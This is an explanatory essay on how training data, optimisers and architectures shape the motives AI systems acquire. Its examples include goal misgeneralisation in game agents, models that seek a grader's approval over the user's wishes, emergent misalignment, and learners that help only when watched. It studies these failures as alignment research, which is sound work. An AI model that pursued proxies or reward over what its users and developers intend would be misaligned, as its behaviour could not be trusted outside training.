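# How optimisers, architectures and training data affect whether AI acquires human-like motivations

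## The question and the terms it needs

Modern AI systems acquire most of their behaviour through training, in which a program adjusts an artificial neural network until its outputs match examples or earn high reward. Developers can observe what the trained system does, but they have more difficulty establishing what it pursues and whether it would still pursue the same thing in unfamiliar situations. The answer depends on the training data, the procedure that adjusts the network, the network's layout, and how the procedure and layout interact with the data. Researchers disagree about whether a machine that learns differently from a brain could acquire motivations like human ones, with kindness as the usual example.

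Suppose one learner is moved by other people's suffering and acts to end it, while another helps because helping brings thanks and praise. During training, both live among people who sometimes fall and hurt themselves, and somebody is always there to applaud a good deed. Both learners help every time, with the same effort, so their records are identical. After training, a child falls over in an empty street. The sympathetic learner stops to help, but the approval-driven learner has nothing to gain and walks on.

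Real people seem to have some of both. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who models the brain as a reward-driven learner, proposes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces a "Sympathy Reward", which makes a friend's suffering unpleasant to witness, and an "Approval Reward", which depends on how friends and admired people seem to feel about oneself. If this hypothesis is roughly right, the empty street separates the two motives less cleanly than it seems to. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* that just imagining an admirer's reaction yields a faint reward, so the approval-driven learner might help the child because it pictures how helping would look. The sympathetic learner might not help, since it can also relieve its discomfort by looking away.

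### How a network learns

A neural network is a large formula. It takes in numbers that encode an image, a sentence or the state of a game and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, adds up the products and passes on a result. These strengths are the network's **weights**, and a large language model has billions of them. The **architecture** is the layout of units, layers and connections, which is fixed before learning begins.

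Training needs a score. When there are correct answers to copy, the score is the **loss**, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from those answers. **Gradient descent** lowers it step by step. For every weight it computes how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly; the full list of these slopes is the gradient. It then nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

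new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The **optimiser** is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, and the line above is its simplest form. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam also rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and Muon reshapes the update to each matrix of weights as a whole.

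In reinforcement learning, the learner acts without a correct answer to copy, a **reward** signal scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Byrnes defines reward as a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself is not a reward.

Reward often comes after many actions, which raises the problem of **credit assignment**, or working out which connections or past actions were responsible for an outcome. Gradient methods assign credit to connections by using calculus to trace the error back through every layer. A brain also needs a **learning rule**, which determines how each connection changes with experience, but a synapse can act only on signals that reach it. A **brain-style learning rule** uses only signals a real synapse could plausibly receive.

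### Why the data leave the matter open

The two learners fit into a network with just two weights. Let *d* be 1 when someone is in distress and *a* be 1 when someone will approve of help. The network's output, the effort it puts into helping, is *s* × *d* + *p* × *a*, where *s* is the weight on distress and *p* the weight on approval. In training, *d* and *a* are always both 1, and the correct effort is 10. The loss is then

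L = (*s* + *p* − 10)²

which is zero whenever the two weights add up to 10. Pure sympathy fits perfectly (10 and 0), and so does pure approval-seeking (0 and 10), along with every mixture in between. The slope of the loss is 2(*s* + *p* − 10) for both weights, so plain gradient descent always changes them by equal amounts, and whatever gap lay between them at the start is still there at the end. In the empty street, where *d* is 1 and *a* is 0, effort is simply *s*.

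| Learner | Final *s* and *p* | Effort when watched | Effort in the empty street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, both weights start at 0 | 5 and 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Gradient descent, *s* starts at 8 and *p* at 0 | 9 and 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Gradient descent, *s* starts at 0 and *p* at 8 | 1 and 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Optimiser that fully adjusts *s* before touching *p*, both start at 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 |
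| Architecture with no connection from *a* | 10, no *p* | 10 | 10 |

All five learners saw the same data and reached zero loss. An **inductive bias** is anything that inclines a learning process towards some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Here, the starting weights, the order of adjustment and the missing connection were each an inductive bias.

Such biases matter when training is **underspecified**, meaning that many different solutions fit the training data equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines this precisely. The risk of a function *f* that a network could compute is its expected loss on data drawn from the training distribution, R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(X), Y)], where X is an input, Y its correct answer and ℓ the loss on that one example. A training procedure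 is underspecified if it could return many functions whose risk is close to the lowest the network could achieve. Fresh test data from the same source cannot rank these functions, yet they may behave very differently on data from elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which is literally the case for the two-weight network.

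The researchers also looked for underspecification in working systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They retrained each system while changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes things like the starting weights. Then they ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour. In every application, ordinary test scores held steady while stress-test results varied from copy to copy. If the data had simply favoured a bad solution, every copy would have failed in the same way. One skin-cancer classifier did have that problem with its data. It relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink really did predict cancer in the training images, so any accurate learner was likely to use it. An AI could fail to learn kindness in the same way,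 if the people who hand out reward prefer flattery to help. Underspecification is subtler, because the good solution fits the data as well as any other and the learner may still not find it.

The outcome depends on both the data and the biases. Networks with the same biases will learn very different things from different data. For example, if we add one training case in which nobody approves and the correct effort is still 10, *s* has to end at 10 wherever it started. Different biases also lead to different solutions on the same data. More varied data narrow the range of solutions, but some features will always occur together in any finite training set.

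Language models show the same dependence. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. One copy's documents appealed to affordability, the other's to American values. They then trained both copies on identical chats expressing that taste, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the affordability model favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American political positions. The earlier documents were data, but they acted as a bias in the later stage, so the line between data and bias depends on which stage one is looking at. Such a bias may not last, since OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of a related kind of early training tended to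 disappear after reasoning training.

Not every design choice matters in every case. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on one narrow task. Changing the learning schedule produced no strong examples of runs that fitted the task as well but behaved better elsewhere. However, the models' internal activity before the narrow training predicted how they scored after it.

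**Goal misgeneralisation** occurs when a learner competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. In the standard example, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) retell in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that more varied training levels reduced such failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that greater skill does not necessarily reduce them, because an agent that plans better may only pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

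### What makes a motivation human-like

A **motivation circuit** is learned internal machinery that both recognises something and pushes behaviour towards or away from it. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing needs some understanding of honesty, but *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* acknowledges that a system can understand such a concept without being motivated by it. The essay still expects this understanding to make human-like motives more likely, because models acquire it so early in training.

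A **human-like motivation** resembles a human motivation in what triggers it, what it aims at and how it extends to new situations, as well as in the behaviour seen in training. The resemblance comes in degrees, and it does not require the same wiring or any felt emotion.

Triggers are the easiest to examine, because a researcher can change one feature of the scene and see whether the AI's behaviour changes as a person's would. On Byrnes's account, human sympathy weakens when the sufferer seems unimportant and can reverse when the sufferer seems to be an enemy.

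Aims are harder to identify, and psychologists have studied them for decades. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) distinguish an ultimate goal, which a person wants for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which is a means to something else. A person blocked from an ultimate goal looks for another way to reach it, but drops an instrumental goal once an easier route bypasses it. A single helpful act cannot show which kind of goal motivated it. Asking is also unreliable because people often do not know their ultimate goals or will not admit them, as In-Mind's *Altruism*, a popular account of the same research, notes. It helps to observe people in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. For example, if a student stays interested in a subject after receiving the grade, the grade was not the only reason for the interest.

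The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a 1986 experiment that comes close to the empty street. Participants read notes from a lonely student named Janet. The experimenters asked some of them to imagine how she felt and others to stay objective, then invited everyone to spend time with her. In one condition, sealed envelopes and other precautions kept a refusal secret, even from Janet. In the other, she and the experimenter would both know. Participants who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than the others whether or not anyone would find out, which counts against fear of disapproval as the explanation but doesn't rule it out. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* notes that people who believe in an all-seeing God never think they are unobserved, and people who imagine admirers, as Byrnes describes, could likewise care about approval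 when nobody is watching.

We could close much of that gap by keeping the audience but making its wishes conflict with the other person's good. Højmark and colleagues built a test of this kind for language models, and their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains why the conflict is needed. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader likes a certain coding style, and starts to write that way. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user likes the style too. So the researchers make the model believe that the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another, then count how often it follows each. The equivalent for the two learners is a crowd that admires people who walk past. The sympathetic learner would still stop for the child, but the approval-driven one would walk past, even if it only imagined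 the crowd.

To count as human-like, a motivation must also show human limits in new cases. Byrnes gives the examples of sympathy failing to reach slaves and extending to teddy bears. In another series of experiments described in the encyclopedia, people who felt empathy for a woman receiving electric shocks tended to offer to take her place even when they were free to leave, but this pattern did not hold when the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful. A machine that helped however much harm it suffered would be kinder than most people and, by this test, less human-like. The test measures resemblance, not whether the resemblance is desirable or safe.

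### The dispute

People acquire kindness partly by reinforcement. Inborn drives supply rewards, and experience with those rewards shapes much of what a person comes to care about. Shard theory is a general account of human values based on this idea. A similar process might therefore make machines kind. One objection is that rewards don't fully determine motives, in children or in networks. Some bias in the brain may lead a praised child to care about others, while a network with the same rewards but different biases might learn to seek approval, or acquire a motive with no human counterpart. A stronger objection, the contingency argument, is that human kindness comes from particular accidents of human nature that a machine would not share.

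People disagree about how similar the inductive biases of humans and AIs are. After reviewing sixteen papers on the inductive biases of SGD and neural networks, Quintin Pope became more inclined to think they are similar. For example, both brains and networks learn through noisy, imperfect updates, which should favour solutions that still work after small changes to the connections. But any learner that copes with the real world probably needs some preference for simple, robust solutions. Brains and networks could share nearly all their biases and still differ in the few that determine whether a learner acquires sympathy or something that only resembles it.

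The disagreement comes down to three questions:

1. With data and reward held fixed, does the learner's design change which motivation circuits form?
2. Do brains and gradient methods differ in the respects that decide between those circuits?
3. Does the difference make human-like motivations hard to obtain?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Design might matter a great deal to how a network recognises objects but leave sympathy and approval-seeking equally easy to learn. Brains and gradient methods might differ in a way that favours kindness in machines, or in a way that works against it but is weak enough for a few well-chosen training cases to outweigh, as one unwatched rescue did in the two-weight network. Inborn rewards complicate the comparison, because a child and a network can differ in what rewards them as well as in how they learn from those rewards,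 and only the second difference is a matter of inductive bias. The pessimistic conclusion follows from how machines learn only if all three answers are yes and the obstacle remains whatever changes developers can make to the data and the reward.

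## How reward and environment form motivation circuits

Reinforcement learning acts on a network one small weight change at a time, so a single update is a good place to see how a motive begins. The simplest method is the policy gradient. A **policy** gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. After every action, the method applies this rule to each weight:

weight change = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

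The learning rate is the step size. The gradient gives the direction to move the weights so that the same action becomes more likely in the same situation, and the logarithm compensates for common actions getting more chances to be reinforced. The reward scales the step, and a negative reward reverses it. The rule doesn't require the network to represent reward, which is only a multiplier that the training program applies from outside.

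### One rewarded rescue

The two-weight network can learn this way. The cues are again *d* for someone's distress and *a* for someone's approval, both of strength 1 and always present together. The network adds up *z* = *s* × *d* + *p* × *a* and helps with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

which is the logistic function. Both weights start at zero, so P is 0.5. Suppose the learner helps and earns a reward of 1. For this policy, the gradient for each weight is (1 − P) times the strength of its cue, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1:

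change in *s* = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05

change in *p* = 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The probability of helping rises from 0.5 to 0.525. If the learner had walked past and earned nothing, the product would have been zero and neither weight would have changed.

Later updates shrink as 1 − P does, but the two weights still receive equal updates. After a hundred rewarded rescues, each weight is about 1.45 and the learner helps 95% of the time. Its behaviour in training can't show which cue it is "after", because a learner with all 2.9 on one weight would behave the same way there. With either cue alone, this learner helps 81% of the time. If the crowd disapproves of helping, so that *a* is −1, the two cues' effects cancel and it helps half the time.

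Small changes to the set-up break the tie. If distress is the more vivid cue, with strength 2, the first update raises *s* by 0.1 and *p* by only 0.05. If nobody is watching, *a* is zero and *p* doesn't change. The learner's history also matters. A learner that has already reached *s* = 4 through unwatched rescues helps 98% of the time. When an approving crowd first appears, a rewarded rescue raises its *p* by only 0.0018, because the existing motive already produces the rewarded behaviour almost every time.

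Most of the agents described below learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a refinement of this method. PPO limits how much one update can change the policy. It also replaces the raw reward with a comparison between the outcome and what a second output, called the critic, predicted. The part that chooses actions is called the actor.

### Shard theory

In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values form in much the same way. In their example, a baby gets some juice into its mouth, and inborn circuitry responds to the sugar with a reward. The reward strengthens the computations that came just before it, such as one that moved an arm towards the juice pouch. That computation is then more likely to run when the baby sees a pouch, so the baby gets more juice and the computation is strengthened further. In time the baby learns to cross the room for a pouch, and to work out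 where one might be when it can't see any.

Pope and Turner call the result a **shard**, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular contexts. Social values would form similarly. CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of someone whose reward circuitry responds to a friend's smile. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

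Many computations are running when a reward arrives, so one reward should strengthen several motives. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, suggests that the brain's inborn circuitry might simply strengthen whatever changed in the last 30 seconds. That would include irrelevant twitches, but they don't reliably precede reward, so they gain little strength over time. More strength goes to a **proxy**, which is something that accompanies reward in training but isn't the intended goal. The overview therefore predicts that a simple learner will pick up every proxy it can represent that brings some extra reward.

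This differs from the expectations that a learner will settle on one arbitrary proxy or that it will pursue reward itself. Whether language models will pursue reward is still an open question, but people seem to be a counterexample. Many know that heroin would strongly activate their reward circuitry, and they avoid it because they foresee the harm it would do to everything else they care about.

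If shard theory is right, a network could acquire something like sympathy alongside many motives with no human counterpart. Developers would then have to ask whether the sympathy exists, how much influence it has, and in which situations.

Critics accept much of the theory but doubt that it is new. They say most of its sound claims already appear in work on predictive processing and in models that treat the mind as a group of competing agents. Neuroscientists had also described a similar competition in the lamprey, a jawless fish. Separate regions of its brain promote fleeing, feeding or mating, and a deeper structure lets the strongest signal through. The overlap might support the theory, but its new vocabulary makes the older research harder to find.

 

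A more serious problem is that "shard" has no mathematical definition, so it is unclear how many units a shard contains, whether units can move between shards, or what would show that a network has two shards rather than one.

Critics also object that the theory neglects top-down influences on learning. People acquire values from instruction, imitation and deliberate thought, and a dieter can avoid the juice on a doctor's advice. *Shard Theory* admits a related gap, that the theory has no good account of how adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward. The overview predicts that the attempt "is probably not going to pan out".

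Some summaries of shard theory hold that a learner's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and relatively little on its architecture. Critics reply that a dog raised like a child would still grow up with a dog's values. Defenders answer that a dog has different inborn rewards and abilities, so its experiences would differ too. Researchers can control what small artificial agents experience, which allows comparisons that are impossible with a dog and a child.

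### Coins, cheese and keys

The best-known experiments on such agents predate shard theory. In the CoinRun experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to run right instead of seeking a coin. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels of a simple video game, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided obstacles but generally ignored the coin.

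The researchers trained more agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more. The researchers also worked out how often an agent would bump into an invisible coin by accident. Even agents that had only seen the coin at the end of levels reached it more often than that, so they may have acquired a weak attraction to the coin along with the habit of running right.

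In one maze experiment, an agent controlling a mouse was trained to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner. In test mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. The researchers then trained a series of agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a corner region, making the region larger for each agent. Performance improved, but the agents relied on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese when the region is small, so the agent loses little reward by doing so.

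Another agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so keys were scarce. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. In Batson and Shaw's terms, collecting keys functioned more like an ultimate goal than an instrumental one.

Even parts of the same network can learn different proxies. The CoinRun critic predicted high reward near the end wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to its predictions. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept running right and passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The researchers attribute this mismatch between actor and critic to different inductive biases. However, the actor learns to choose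 actions while the critic learns to predict reward, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of inductive bias from that of the training task.

### When the telling cases are rare

Even if 2% of levels can change what an agent pursues, such levels can be too rare to rule out an agent that pursues the proxy, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if the best way to pursue the proxy there falls well short on the true goal. Suppose a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy on every level can meet that standard.

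For example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so a training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce it. The theorem shows that this failure is possible, but its likelihood depends on the learner's inductive biases, which the theorem leaves out.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret, the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best possible return there. An adversary picks the levels where regret is highest, and the learner tries to minimise that regret. For example, if a mouse learns to go to the corner instead of the cheese, the adversary keeps picking levels where the cheese is somewhere else. In theory, any policy within ε of the optimum on this objective is also within ε of the best true return under any later mix of the same levels.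 In their experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly drawn levels, although they sometimes failed.

The approach assumes that developers can create the distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour in them. A programmer can do both for a mouse in a maze, but to train kindness, developers would need many convincing empty-street scenarios and a reliable way to score the learner's behaviour in them.

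In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) give one reason to expect simple proxies. They extend singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning trades accuracy against complexity, to reinforcement learning. They measure a policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is derived from the shape of the regret function around that policy. The theory predicts that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In a gridworld, a game played on a small grid, they saw regret fall in sharp steps as complexity rose.

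This may help to explain why agents in CoinRun learn to run right instead of looking for the coin. If running right is simpler, the agent should learn it first. Because the coin is always at the end of the level during training, running right already has little regret, so further training does little to change the behaviour. Elliott and colleagues did not test CoinRun, however, and what is simple for a network may not be what seems simple to a person.

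### Inside the maze network

Behaviour alone can't show what mechanism produces it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the maze networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project Turner supervised. The network had 3.5 million weights and was trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region.

The researchers first watched the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. An efficient route-planner would ignore the straight-line distance because walls may block the way. That this distance helped predict the agent's choice suggests that seeing cheese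 nearby helps trigger the pursuit, although the researchers were less confident about this distance than about the number of steps.

About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels out of 128 that tracked the cheese. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, with high values at the position corresponding to the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' values with those from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. If the channels had carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should have been close to zero.

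Next, the researchers edited the network while it ran, without retraining it. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at this stage of the network often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. They scored each edit by the mouse's typical probability of taking each correct step towards the target. Editing one channel scored 0.647 on average, and editing all eleven scored 0.695. At 0.695 per step, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is under 3%. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese. Targets far from the path to the top-right corner were harder to reach.

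The researchers also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese and took the difference, which they called the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction.

The eleven channels clearly supply the input to a motivation circuit by detecting the cheese, but it is less clear that they also drive the agent towards it. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the edit stopped the agent from detecting the cheese but left any attraction to it intact.

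The results fit shard theory's prediction of several motives that become active in different contexts. The training environment also affected which motives appeared. Networks trained with cheese only in the corner square or a two-by-two corner region did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area, while those trained with larger regions did, at least sometimes.

### Same training, different seed

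In another maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which seemed to show a general bias towards colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more mundane explanation, which was that shrinking the images for the network had made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. They redrew the objects in pure colours, simplified the maze and trained over 1,000 agents. In one set of 100 agents that differed only in random seed, most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many chose the line and others chose the gem, and most remained competent at reaching objects.

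Computer images store colour in red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and training doesn't favour either. An agent that relied on green would treat a green line as its goal, so it would seem to choose by shape. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so the channel explains much of the pattern but not all.

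Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Just one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained a few copies would probably never have seen that preference. The seed set both the starting weights and the training levels, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But it shows that agents can acquire different goals even when the reward, algorithm and architecture are the same.

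### How earlier goals shape later ones

More recent work tries to predict such preferences from an agent's training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and another 96 learned one goal and then trained on a second. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

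The agents never had to choose between objects during training, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents were most drawn to crosses and least drawn to black, which was also the colour of the walls.

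Earlier goals persisted after agents were trained on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. Earlier goals could also prevent new ones from forming. An agent trained on another red object and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that closely resembles the rewarded rescue. In that example, a rewarded act of helping changes each weight in proportion to 1 − P, and helping happens with probability P, so the average change is proportional to P × (1 − P). Their model of an agent trained on a single object uses

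average change in **w** = (1 − τ*v*) × P × (1 − P) × Sᵀ**φ**

Here **w** is a short list of hidden values, **φ** lists the goal's features, *v* is the value the agent places on the goal, and P is the probability of reaching the goal. τ allows for some randomness in behaviour and stops the growth once *v* reaches 1/τ. The matrix S records how readily the network learns about each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another.

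In the fitted model, a cross has a learning strength of 8.9, compared with 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. An agent trained on a red cross should therefore learn mostly about crosses, while one trained on a red diamond should learn mostly about red, and the agents behaved this way. With 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting object present, the model correctly predicted the favoured object in about 88% of clear-cut cases.

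Including the earlier goal improved the model's predictions more than including the order of the goals. On agents it had not seen, the full model had a prediction error of 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. The error was 0.207 for a version that used only the latest goal and 0.155 for one that used both goals but ignored their order. Order made a clear difference mainly when the two goals shared a feature.

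Brown and Young note that their model resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of animal conditioning, which predicts an effect called blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food. The same thing happened to *p* when the crowd arrived late. If this also applies to social motives, a learner that first earns reward through approval might learn little from distress, and one that starts with unwatched rescues might be harder to train to seek approval. Nobody has shown this for kindness, but the resemblance gives some reason to expect animals and small artificial agents to form motives similarly in this respect.

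The preference for shape is less likely to be general. Brown and Young link it to a known bias of convolutional networks, which process images through small filters that scan the whole picture. But the agents that chose the yellow gem were convolutional networks too, and they appeared to favour colour. The two studies differed in network details and in how they drew the objects, and either difference could matter. Brown and Young used one algorithm, one architecture and one seed for each training sequence, and they propose testing other architectures and algorithms.

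## What the optimiser contributes

Brown and Young's agents might have learned different goals with a different optimiser. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser affects what kind of solution a network finds, as well as how quickly it finds one. Changing the updates also changes credit assignment, and a single training example is enough to show the effect.

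### Two optimisers and one example

A network has two weights, both starting at zero. It receives the input (1, 2) and outputs *w*₁ + 2*w*₂. The correct output is 1, so the loss is (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 1)², and any pair of weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 1 fits perfectly.

The slope for the second weight is always twice the slope for the first. At the start, the slopes are −2 and −4. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2) and then to (0.15, 0.3). Each step halves the error, so the weights converge to (0.2, 0.4).

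**Sign descent** uses only the sign of each slope, so here it moves both weights by the same amount at every step. With a step size of 1/30, it reaches (1/3, 1/3) after ten steps.

| Optimiser | Final weights | Answer to (1, 2) | Answer to (2, −1) | Answer to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.2 and 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sign descent | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose the first input stands for someone's distress and the second for a more vivid sign of approval. The last column then represents the empty street, where there is distress but no sign of approval. A learner trained with gradient descent helps there with a fifth of its usual effort, and one trained with sign descent helps with a third. The two optimisers give the same result when both cues are equally strong, as in the earlier two-weight network.

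Of all the weights that fit the data, gradient descent found those with the smallest sum of squares, while sign descent found those with the smallest maximum absolute value. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that found the same contrast between gradient descent and Adam in linear classifiers. Adam's first step is a sign-descent step, but its later steps differ because it averages over recent gradients.

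### The effect of finite steps

If gradient descent took infinitely small steps, the weights would follow a smooth path downhill. A real step has a finite length, set by the learning rate η, and it follows the slope at its starting point even if the slope changes along the way. We can work out the effect of this by looking for a second loss, L̃, whose smooth path would end where the real step ends.

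Write ∇L for the gradient and ‖∇L‖² for the sum of its squared slopes. Following the smooth path on L̃ for a time η moves the weights by

−η∇L̃ + (η²/4)∇‖∇L̃‖²

plus smaller terms, while one real step on L moves them by −η∇L. The two movements match, up to terms in η³, if

L̃ = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Gradient descent therefore behaves like a smooth descent on a loss that also penalises steep slopes. This effect is called **implicit gradient regularisation**, where "implicit" means that nobody wrote the penalty into the loss. For example, if L = *w*²/2, *w* starts at 1 and η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent takes *w* to 0.9. The smooth path takes it to 0.9048 on L and to 0.9003 on the penalised loss L̃.

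The penalty is zero at every perfect solution, since all the slopes there are zero, so it can only affect which solution the weights reach by bending their path. In the example above, it couldn't bend the path because every gradient pointed along (1, 2), so any step size small enough to converge would have led to (0.2, 0.4).

In a two-layer network, the size of the training steps can affect which solution the network reaches. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, and is trained to make *uv* = 1 with loss (*uv* − 1)². With infinitely small steps, *u*² − *v*² never changes, so any initial imbalance between the two weights remains. A finite step with learning rate η multiplies *u*² − *v*² by 1 − 4η²(*uv* − 1)². If the learning rate is 0.1 and the error, *uv* − 1, is 1, the imbalance shrinks by 4% in one step, and it stops shrinking when the error reaches zero.

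### Gradient noise and the memory of the start

SGD estimates the gradient from random batches, which adds noise. With *b* examples in a batch, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/*b*. Each step multiplies the estimate by the learning rate η, so it adds random movement with a variance proportional to η²/*b*. Covering a given stretch of the smooth path takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total random variance over that stretch is proportional to η/*b*. The ratio of learning rate to batch size therefore sets the noise level, and doubling both leaves it roughly the same.

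Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much of a network's starting point survives training. They trained ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, on a standard set of small photographs, varying the scale of the random starting weights from 0.1 to 2.5 with ten seeds per setting. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest.

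| Training recipe, batches of 128 | Gap in test accuracy across starting scales (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay), learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 |

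Training SGD at the lowest learning rate for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged. Smaller batches narrowed the gap at higher learning rates. With batches of 16, the gaps for the three plain SGD recipes were 22.8, 9.7 and 4.5 points. Recipes with similar ratios of learning rate to batch size had similar gaps, such as 8.1 points at a ratio of about 0.0008 and 9.7 at about 0.0006. Das and colleagues propose that SGD forgets at a rate set by the sum of η²/*b* over all steps. For a fixed number of passes through the data, this sum depends only on the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

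A well-tuned SGD recipe, with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, closed the gap and reached 94.2% accuracy. How much of its earlier state a network keeps therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not just on the choice between SGD and Adam.

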